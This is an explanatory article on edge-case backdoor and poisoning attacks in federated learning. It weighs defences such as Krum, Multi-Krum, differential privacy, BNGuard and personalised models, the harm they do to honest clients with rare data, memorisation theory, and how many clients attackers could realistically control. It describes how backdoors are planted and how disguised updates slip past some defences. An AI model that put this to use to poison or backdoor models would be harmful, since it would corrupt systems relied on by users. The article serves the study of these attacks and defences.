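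IBA beats the edge-case attack in every column, but it requires the attacker to alter each input when the model is in use, which the edge-case attack does not. The altered pictures already fooled the CIFAR-10 network up to 60 percent of the time before any malicious training, so part of IBA's success comes from adversarial examples.

These comparisons cover only small images. BackFed also includes tweets and Reddit posts, where the attacker used fixed sentences and multiplied its updates. On both, with no defence on the server, backdoor accuracy stayed above 95 percent for 200 rounds after the attack ended. The tests of the newer defences FAROS, TASER, and Hammer and Anvil include no rare-input language backdoors like those of Wang and colleagues, which used tweets about Yorgos Lanthimos and sentences about Athens.

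## What defence costs honest users with unusual data

FAROS lowered main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points. A drop of that size could reflect a small loss for every user or a large loss for a few. Wang and colleagues argue that the harm from stopping edge-case backdoors falls mainly on honest clients with unusual data.

Honest clients with unusual data can look like attackers. Suppose w₂ is 0 in the airplane-or-truck model, and two clients have pictures of planes in an unfamiliar airline's colours. An honest client labels them "airplane" and returns w₂ = 0.2, while an attacker labels them "truck" and returns −0.2. Everyone else returns 0. The two updates have the same length and are equally far from the rest, so a rule that compares only lengths and distances cannot distinguish the honest update from the malicious one. The signs differ, but the server would need to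 see a photograph to determine which sign is right.

### Krum and the clients with unusual planes

On the plane task, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten of the 200 honest clients, then counted how often the server used each client's updates. Krum never selected an update from any of the ten, though random selection would have taken about one update in 20 from them. Multi-Krum accepted some of their updates, but only when several of the ten took part in the same round. With ten clients picked at random from 200, that happens in about 8 percent of rounds.

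The researchers ran another experiment to find out how exclusion affects a client's accuracy. They divided CIFAR-10 at random among 91 honest clients, all of whom took part in every round, and gave one of them 588 additional photographs of WOW Airlines planes, correctly labelled. For 50 consecutive rounds, an attacker trained on Southwest planes labelled "truck". The researchers compared the clients using the accuracy parity ratio,

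min p_i / max p_i

where p_i is the model's accuracy on client i's data. The ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate for everyone and 0 if it gets everything wrong for some client.

Suppose each client has 550 ordinary pictures and the model classifies 80 percent of them correctly. If it recognises only 10 percent of the WOW planes, the WOW client's accuracy is (440 + 59) / 1,138, or 44 percent, and the ratio is 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55. The average accuracy over all 91 clients falls by only 0.4 percentage points, so an operator watching the average would miss the problem.

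Krum kept backdoor accuracy low, but it rejected the WOW client as well as the attacker. The model then did poorly on WOW planes, which CIFAR-10 doesn't contain, and the ratio was low. Without a defence the ratio was higher, but the attacker planted the backdoor.

Rarity may not be the only reason Krum rejected the WOW client. The extra photographs gave that client about twice as much data as anyone else, and Wang and colleagues separately found that clients with more data tend to send longer updates. A control client with 588 extra pictures of ordinary planes would have shown how much the amount of data mattered.

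The ratio also leaves out the people whom the backdoor harms. None of the 91 honest clients had Southwest planes, so the model's mistakes on those planes didn't lower any p_i. If one client had held many Southwest planes, the ratio would probably have been low even without a defence. Choosing whether to use Krum is therefore partly a choice between two groups of users with unusual planes.

The accuracy parity ratio can be misleading in other ways. If the WOW client had only 29 unusual pictures, its accuracy in the example would be 76 percent and the ratio 0.96, although the model would be just as bad at recognising WOW planes. A model that guesses at random for everyone also has a ratio close to 1. The ratio is informative only alongside the accuracies themselves, preferably with a separate accuracy for the rare inputs.

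### Why noise costs rare groups more

Wang and colleagues again divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest clients in the test where enough noise removed the backdoor. Accuracy fell more on correctly labelled Southwest planes than on ordinary planes or on the test set as a whole, even though the model could now get right any Southwest plane it stopped classifying as a truck. The noise apparently erased both the attacker's error and what the model had learned about these planes from the honest clients.

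Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found a similar effect with no attacker present. They trained a network on MNIST digits after reducing the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, while 2s remained common. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 97 percent on 8s and 99 percent on 2s. With differentially private training at an ε of 6.23, accuracy fell to 77 percent on 8s and 98 percent on 2s.

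Clipping or noise alone did less damage, leaving accuracy on the 8s at 93 percent. The combination is worse because clipping limits how much rare examples can change the model, and noise then obscures what remains. This experiment clipped each training example's gradient to a length of 1. A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s, so their combined gradient could have a length of at most 2 or 3, compared with up to 28 for the 28 or so images of a common digit. The noise was the same for both. After 60 passes through the data, the gradients for the 8s still had an average length of 110, which means the network had a lot left to learn about them, but clipping removed more than 99 percent of that length.

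Longer training didn't close the gap. Larger batches reduced it, but they also weakened the privacy guarantee.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in photographs of faces, where 500 of 30,000 training images showed people with darker skin, and in tweets, where 1,000 of 61,000 were in African-American English. But rarity doesn't explain every result. In a set of nature photographs, reptiles were relatively rare, but the private model recognised them well.

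Their federated experiment gave a less clear result. The researchers trained a next-word model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, clipping each client's update as a federated defence would. The private models reached over 18 percent accuracy, close to the ordinary model's 18.3 percent, but used a smaller range of words. They did worse than the ordinary model for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and about as well for users with large ones. This doesn't quite match the paper's introduction, which says that users with bigger vocabularies lose most. The private models did better for users with tiny vocabularies, because those users wrote mostly emojis and symbols, which the researchers had replaced with a single placeholder that was easy to predict.

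### Learning from a single example

An operator might hope to design a training method that ignores isolated examples and remains accurate. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a mathematical reason why this can fail. He defines how far a training method A memorises the label y_i of example x_i in a dataset S as

P(the model answers y_i on x_i after training on S) − P(the same after training on S without example i)

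If a model recognises a certain plane in 90 percent of training runs that include its photograph and in 20 percent of runs that don't, the memorisation score is 0.7.

In Feldman's theory, the data consist of many groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle, and a training set of n examples contains just one example of some groups. Such a group may be so rare that it will hardly ever appear again, and then memorising its label is useless. Or it may have a frequency of around 1/n, and so will appear again in future inputs. The learner cannot tell from a single example which kind of group it came from.

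Suppose a training set has n examples, drawn from a population with 1,000 groups of frequency 1/n and 50,000 groups that are a hundred times rarer. About 368 of the more frequent groups and 495 of the rarer ones will appear exactly once in the training set. A method that ignores all 863 single examples avoids learning 495 nearly useless labels, but it fails on 368 groups that matter.

Feldman proves that the expected error of any method is at least

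the lowest possible error + τ₁ × the expected number of single examples that the method gets wrong

where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a group that appears once. He calculates it for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. In that case τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their group. With ten equally common classes, a method that can only guess their labels gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to a lowest possible error of about 15 percent.

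This assumes that the method can't work out the label from the rest of the data. A network trained on thousands of other planes may recognise a Southwest plane without memorising any examples of one. The argument applies better to rare inputs that the model gets wrong, as it did with many of the WOW planes.

*Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) shows the same harm in a simpler setting. One class lies around the point 1 on a line, most of the other class around −1, and a rare part of that other class around 3, so no single cut can separate the classes. If the rare part makes up 10 percent of its class, a classifier limited to one cut gets at least about 5 percent of all inputs wrong, even when the clusters are far apart. A classifier that can give the rare part its own region has an error close to zero.

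Some experiments support the theory. Feldman reports that, in later work with Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorised examples from image datasets significantly reduced accuracy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites similar evidence from language tasks, although it warns that the theoretical settings may not carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of rare features.

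A method that memorises rare examples will also memorise false ones. Feldman shows that learning even noisy labels can help, as long as the label given is still the most likely one. Another survey, *SoK* (2023), states that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups during training. An attacker with mislabelled planes therefore benefits from the same memorisation that an honest client with unusual planes depends on.

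### When false examples match the true ones

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) use Feldman's model of groups to derive an impossibility result. Their attacker adds mislabelled examples of one group to a centrally held training set and needs no trigger. Adding fewer than 150 such pictures to 25,000 genuine ones raised a network's error on one cluster of CIFAR-10 pictures by 74 percentage points.

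Their theorem concerns methods that choose between two labels separately for each group. If n examples come from k groups, an attacker needs to add at most n/k examples to reduce any such method's chance of returning the model it would have learned from clean data to below 50%. The smallest group has at most n/k examples, so the attacker can match every true label in it with a false one. For 50,000 examples in 1,000 groups, that takes at most 50 falsely labelled examples. An edge-case attacker may need fewer, since honest clients may have no examples of the group.

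Jagielski and colleagues note that real methods may not decide group by group. In their experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with twice as many false examples as true ones. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also finds that some groups are much easier to attack than others. The theorem covers only automatic defences. People could check a diverse set of labelled examples, though they would need some idea of which groups to include.

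The same paper shows how a filter can harm the people it is meant to protect. In an artificial case, a group had 20 genuine examples, and the attacker added 30 false ones. TRIM, a defence that discards the examples the model fits worst, threw out genuine ones because the model had already learned the false label. In a test on photographs of faces, another filter caught every false example but discarded 25.7 percent of the training set. The attack had raised the targeted group's error by 22.2 percentage points, and the increase was still 18.8 points after filtering.

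Leaving out defences can be just as unfair. In a test on census data, the attack reduced the accuracy of income predictions for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4 to 76.7 percent.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the difference between a backdoor and a natural feature is largely artificial unless the defender makes assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some training pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". These pictures were plausible and correctly labelled, yet the trained model tended to label other pictures "cat" when they contained a hat. Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label a picture "deer".

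These examples are persuasive, but they don't prove impossibility. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training set. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with it changes the model's output on other inputs that have it. If the model's score on such inputs is 0.1 with no examples and 0.5 with one, the strength at that point is 0.4. Their defence removes the examples with the strongest feature. But they point out that a rare dog breed can also be a strong feature by this measure, because a single photograph may teach the model a lot about it. The defence could therefore remove honest rare data when there is no backdoor, or when the backdoor is weaker than the rare feature.

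### Where the conflict is proved

Full differential privacy creates this conflict by definition, because it limits the influence of every client, honest or not. Suppose that only one client has photographs of a certain airline's planes, and that 20 percent of training runs without this client would produce a model that recognises them. At ε = 0.1, ignoring the small δ term, including the client can raise this to at most 22.1 percent. No training method can raise that limit without weakening the guarantee that stops a lone attacker.

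The conflict eases when honest clients with the rare data outnumber the attackers. If 20 clients have photographs of the airline, the factor is e², or about 7.4, and the guarantee no longer prevents the model from learning to recognise the planes. For five attackers, the factor is still only 1.65. Differential privacy therefore prevents the model from learning what only one or two people's data could teach it, but the model can still learn some rare things that more people share.

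Wang and colleagues observed the conflict in experiments with Krum and Multi-Krum, but they didn't prove that every rule must have it. A server can't distinguish true labels from false ones if it has only the updates and no other information about the planes, but the shared model usually contains some relevant information. If the model already classifies Southwest planes correctly, an honest client has little to change, while an attacker has to change the existing answer and may need a larger update. The hardest case is an honest client whose rare data contradict the model, because that client also needs to change the model's answers.

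### Personal models and groups of clients

A server can also stop requiring everyone to use the same model. In Ditto, a method that Tian Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, each client trains a personal model v alongside the shared model w by minimising

F_i(v) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖²

Here F_i is the error on the client's own data, and λ sets how closely the personal model must resemble the shared one. With a small λ, the WOW client could learn to recognise its own planes even if Krum rejected all its updates.

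The same approach can undo a backdoor for a client that has correct examples. Suppose a backdoor has moved w₂ to −3 in the airplane-or-truck model, and the client's own Southwest pictures give an error of v₂²/2, which is lowest at v₂ = 0. The best personal value of v₂ is then −3λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1 it is −1.5, so the plane scores 0.5 and the model classifies it correctly. With λ = 4 it is −2.4, and the model still classifies the plane as a truck.

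A client without any Southwest pictures gets no such protection, because its personal model keeps the shared value of −3. Personal models also don't pass on what an excluded client has learned, so the WOW client would recognise its planes but nobody else's model would improve. Feldman argues for learning rare examples because they help with similar inputs later, including other people's.

Grouping similar clients and training a model for each group would let several people with the same unusual data learn from one another. Ten honest clients with Southwest planes might form a group in which their updates were normal and an attacker's stood out. Multi-Krum likewise accepted such clients only when several took part together. But a client with unique data would be in a group of one, and an attacker who mixed enough ordinary pictures with the rare ones might join the largest group. The server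 also can't use secure aggregation in the usual way if it forms the groups by comparing individual updates.

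## How rare the inputs are and how realistic the attack is

An edge-case attacker needs inputs that few honest clients have but that users still produce often enough for the error to matter. The attacker also needs to control enough clients to train the error into the model. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the inputs and sets how many clients the attacker controls.

### Rare inputs and foreign ones

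Wang and colleagues describe their examples as in-distribution and treat them as edge cases because the original datasets don't contain them. But absence from a dataset is weak evidence of how rare something is. If a random sample of N pictures contains none of a certain kind, that kind probably makes up less than 3/N of the population. For the 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, this limit is one in 20,000, and the true share could be anything below that. CIFAR-10 is also not a random sample of the photographs on people's phones, so the limit may not hold for users of a deployed model.

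One reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues found the construction of the edge sets loosely defined. The reviewer suspected that almost any data from outside MNIST, even CIFAR photographs, would have as low a density as the Swedish church-record digits. The researchers conceded that a backdoor on such photographs would work in a digit reader, but said it would be less practical because people are unlikely to use a digit reader on photographs of animals and vehicles. They also agreed that constructing a good edge set is not trivial.

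An edge case must be both improbable and plausible, but the density estimate tests only whether it is improbable. Someone still has to judge whether users would ever submit the input, which depends on the service. For example, nineteenth-century Swedish handwriting is unusual for an app that reads American forms but routine for one that transcribes parish registers.

When another reviewer questioned how improbable the edge sets were, the researchers pointed to their density plot and added that the attack's success supported the claim. The second argument is circular if rarity is supposed to explain the success. They also suggested checking accuracy on a representative test set, since a backdoor that doesn't lower it must cover only a small part of the distribution. That is true, but the check is coarse. With 10,000 test pictures, an accuracy of 80 percent has a sampling error of about 0.4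 percentage points, so the operator could miss a backdoor that affects one input in 500 as easily as one that affects one in a million.

### Why the probability of a picture is hard to define

A camera almost never produces exactly the same picture twice, so nobody can measure a picture's probability by counting how often it appears. Researchers instead estimate a density, which depends on the numbers used to describe the picture. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout. If a program stores y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2√y), which is 5 when x is 0.1 and about 0.56 when x is 0.9. The first input is now nine times as dense as the second. Each layer of a network also changes the numbers that describe a picture, so the picture can be an outlier in one layer and ordinary in another.

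An input can have a low density without being unusual. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers. If each were drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density would be highest where all of them are 0, but a typical draw would have a log density about 1,536 lower. Almost every draw would come from this low-density region, because it is much larger than the centre.

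The share of users' inputs that belong to a group, such as one airline's planes, is easier to interpret, but it still depends on the population and on how broadly the group is defined.

The same difficulty arises in separating edge-case from semantic backdoors. In reply to a reviewer, the researchers contrasted planes in a blue sky, which are common, with WOW Airlines planes, which are probably rare. They suggested that cars with racing stripes had not been rare enough for the data-only attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried. But racing stripes were rare in that experiment too, and only the attacker had pictures of them. Honest clients had thousands of other cars, just as they had thousands of other planes in the later experiment. The earlier attacker also took part only once, which may explain the attack's failure better than the choice of input.

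Rarity also depends on how the pictures are spread among clients. In the researchers' test with equal numbers of right and wrong labels, five of the 200 honest clients held all 100 correct plane pictures. With ten clients per round, about 77 percent of rounds include none of those five. If 100 clients had held one picture each, nearly every round would have included at least one of them, though each would have done less to correct the error. An input is therefore rare enough to be useful to an attacker if few clients hold it, even if those clients hold many copies.

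### How often a clean model makes the same mistake

Wang and colleagues write that a federated model would normally classify edge-case inputs correctly. They don't say in the text how often an unattacked model already gives the answer the attacker wants, and that rate probably varies widely across their tasks.

For the Cretan costumes, the attacker's answer was one of 1,000 classes picked at random, so a clean model would seldom give it by accident. The tweet classifier had only two possible answers and was right 75 percent of the time before the attack. If its mistakes were evenly divided between the two, it would already have labeled about a quarter of the admiring tweets negative. One of the Athens sentences was "Crime rate in Athens is high", and a clean model might well predict "high". For Southwest planes, the tests in which Götz and colleagues' detector stopped every attacker suggest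 that a clean model would give the attacker's answer roughly 9 to 19 percent of the time.

If a clean model gives the attacker's answer on a share b of the inputs and the attacked model gives it on a share a, the attack has changed

(a − b) / (1 − b)

of the answers it needed to change, assuming that it didn't undo any of the original mistakes. With a backdoor accuracy of 50 percent and a clean rate of 15 percent, this is 41 percent. The correction is small for a strong attack but large for a weak one. At a backdoor accuracy of 20 percent, it leaves only 6 percent.

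### Related attacks on natural-looking inputs

In *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) ran a simple but proper control by training each model a second time without the malicious updates. Their attacker uses inputs from entirely outside the distribution, which Wang and colleagues excluded. In the main tests, a photograph classifier learns to give handwritten digits a label the attacker chose.

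In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) use image-editing software to add a natural-looking attribute to ordinary inputs. One backdoor makes a model classify people wearing sunglasses as black-haired. Another makes it misread a stop sign that has a small blue hat above it, and an attacker could also place such a hat on a real sign.

The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer. Herath and colleagues give no rate for an unattacked model in their results tables.

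| Inputs | Malicious clients | No attack | Attack, plain averaging | Attack, Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier | 20% | 5.9% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Digits shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier | 20% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 99.9% |
| Faces with sunglasses (ResNet-18) | 25% | – | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| Stop signs with a blue hat (VGG-16) | 25% | – | 100.0% | 98.4% |

The control leaves little doubt that the attack caused the errors on the digits. The sunglasses result is harder to judge, because a model guessing among the four hair colours would answer "black" a quarter of the time. Sunglasses are also not rare. The sunglasses backdoor succeeded when two of the eight clients were malicious and all eight took part in every round, so attackers with that much influence may not need rare inputs.

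Xu and colleagues confirmed that foreign inputs make a simple attack easy to detect, but not a disguised one. Multi-Krum accepted 5.5 percent of the malicious updates in the simple attack and 60.5 percent when the attackers made their updates resemble honest ones.

Their own defence, BNGuard, accepted 0.75 percent of the disguised updates. It relies on batch normalisation, a common component of image networks that keeps running averages of the activations. Training on digits shifts these averages because digits look so unlike photographs. Southwest planes still look like planes, so they would presumably shift the averages less. BNGuard also could not have protected the plane classifier that Wang and colleagues attacked, because they had removed batch normalisation from it.

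Foreign inputs can matter outside the laboratory. Xu and colleagues also trained a traffic-sign reader to give house numbers the attacker's label, and the attack succeeded 93.9 percent of the time against Multi-Krum and 5.1 percent against BNGuard. But a sign reader has no correct answer for a house number, and the harm depends on whether the rest of the car's software ever sends house numbers to it.

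In language models, the rare input can be a single word. Xu and colleagues classify the attack in Yoo and Kwak's *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) as an edge-case attack. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Honest clients who never type a word tend to change its embedding very little, just as clients without the airline's planes don't change w₂ in the airplane-or-truck model. A word that nobody uses would be the easiest to attack, but the attacker would have to insert it into the text, which would make it a trigger rather than an edge case.

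### How many clients an attacker could control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that most of these experiments give the attacker far more clients than a real one is likely to have. For systems that train on phones, the researchers consider it realistic for an attacker to corrupt the data of up to 0.1 percent of clients. They put the limit at 0.01 percent for an attacker who alters the updates themselves, which requires breaking into the device. These figures come from surveys and discussions with experts, not from counts of compromised phones. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, and one of them, Kairouz, had also worked on the clipping experiments by Sun and colleagues.

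Gboard had about a billion installations at the time, so even 0.01 percent would be 100,000 phones. Buying that many would cost $2.5 million at the researchers' estimate of $25 for a cheap device. An attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or compromise a popular app, but would have to avoid malware scanners and keep up with changes to the training software. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a team with those skills could make more money from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware.

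Wang and colleagues' claimed range of 0.5 to 1 percent is five to ten times the limit for corrupted data, and 50 to 100 times the limit for altered updates. The airplane-or-truck model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the server uses plain averaging with equal weights and no clipping. A share f of all clients are attackers who return w₂ = −10, and a share h are honest clients with correct pictures who return w₂ = 0. Everyone else leaves w₂ unchanged. Over many rounds, w₂ settles around

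−10f / (f + h)

The attack needs a value below −2, so it succeeds only if h is less than 4f. The factor of four comes from the example's numbers, but any such model has a ratio like this. The table applies the formula to ten million phones.

| Share of attackers | Attackers | Rounds needed if nobody corrects the error | Honest phones needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | About 22 | 400,000 |
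| 0.1% | 10,000 | About 220 | 40,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | About 2,200 | 4,000 |

With a smaller share of attackers, the attack is slower and the input has to be rarer. A large airline's planes could easily appear on more than 4,000 phones out of ten million, and perhaps on more than 40,000, but admiring remarks about one film director might appear on fewer than 4,000.

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that reduce accuracy on all inputs, not backdoors. They found that simple defences such as norm clipping kept the loss of accuracy below one percentage point in most settings, even with 1 percent of clients malicious. Without a defence, altered updates from 0.01 percent of clients lowered accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4 to 73.4 percent. The success of clipping here doesn't carry over to backdoors on rare inputs, because an attack on all inputs has to overcome the honest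 updates of every client. Their estimates of how many clients an attacker could control still apply, since breaking into a phone is equally hard whatever the attacker does next.

The percentages are less informative when the clients are institutions, because one dishonest hospital in a group of ten is already 10 percent of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates unlikely in such groups because the members are bound by contracts and have professionally maintained software. Those protections would not stop a rogue employee who can edit a hospital's records.

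### A test under less favourable conditions

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated six backdoor attacks, including the edge-case attack, under conditions meant to resemble real use. The simulation has 100 clients, 1 to 10 percent of them malicious, and the server picks ten clients at random each round. Clients differ in their data, computing power and connections, and the server uses plain averaging without a defence.

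Random selection of clients constrains attackers. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 clients to be 99 percent certain of getting at least four of the ten places in a round. A particular client has a one in 100,000 chance of being picked five rounds in a row. Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who waited to be picked, so their attack doesn't depend on such luck.

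Under these conditions, most attacks became less reliable, and their success varied more between datasets. However, Chen and colleagues report that the edge-case attack remained consistently effective on Texas100, where three other attacks did much worse. Texas100 is a set of 67,330 hospital discharge records that the model sorts into 100 categories. They consider this one of the more worrying results because the attack also did little harm to the main task. They plot the success rates as curves but don't give the numbers in the text.

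This result is hard to interpret for rare inputs because Chen and colleagues don't say which hospital records they treated as edge cases or which label they gave those records. Even their lowest share of malicious clients, 1 percent, is ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for corrupted data.

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for building or simulating federated systems, and list a defence against malicious updates for only three (IBM's, Alibaba's and an academic platform called Flower). Shejwalkar and colleagues had already written that plain averaging was the only rule in practical use. An attacker who does control enough clients may therefore face few defences, though a company can add ones that its platform doesn't supply.

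### Who would gain, and who would be harmed

An edge-case backdoor suits an attacker with a particular target. A company might want software to misjudge praise for a competitor, for example, or someone might want a keyboard to suggest insults about a city. The attack offers little to someone who wants money quickly. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that anyone who controls an app on many phones could change what the app does without corrupting a model. But that would affect only the phones the attacker controls, whereas a backdoor in the shared model reaches everyone who uses it.

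A backdoor can matter even if it causes few errors. Suppose a service handles 100 million inputs a day and a backdoor affects one in 100,000. The backdoor then causes 1,000 errors a day but lowers the model's average accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. Poor word suggestions would leave hardly anyone worse off, but a few misread road signs or misclassified patients could do serious harm.

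The errors also affect the same people each time. To show how badly a model can fail a small group, Wang and colleagues cite reports of image classifiers attaching racist labels to pictures of people from minorities, though no attacker caused those failures.
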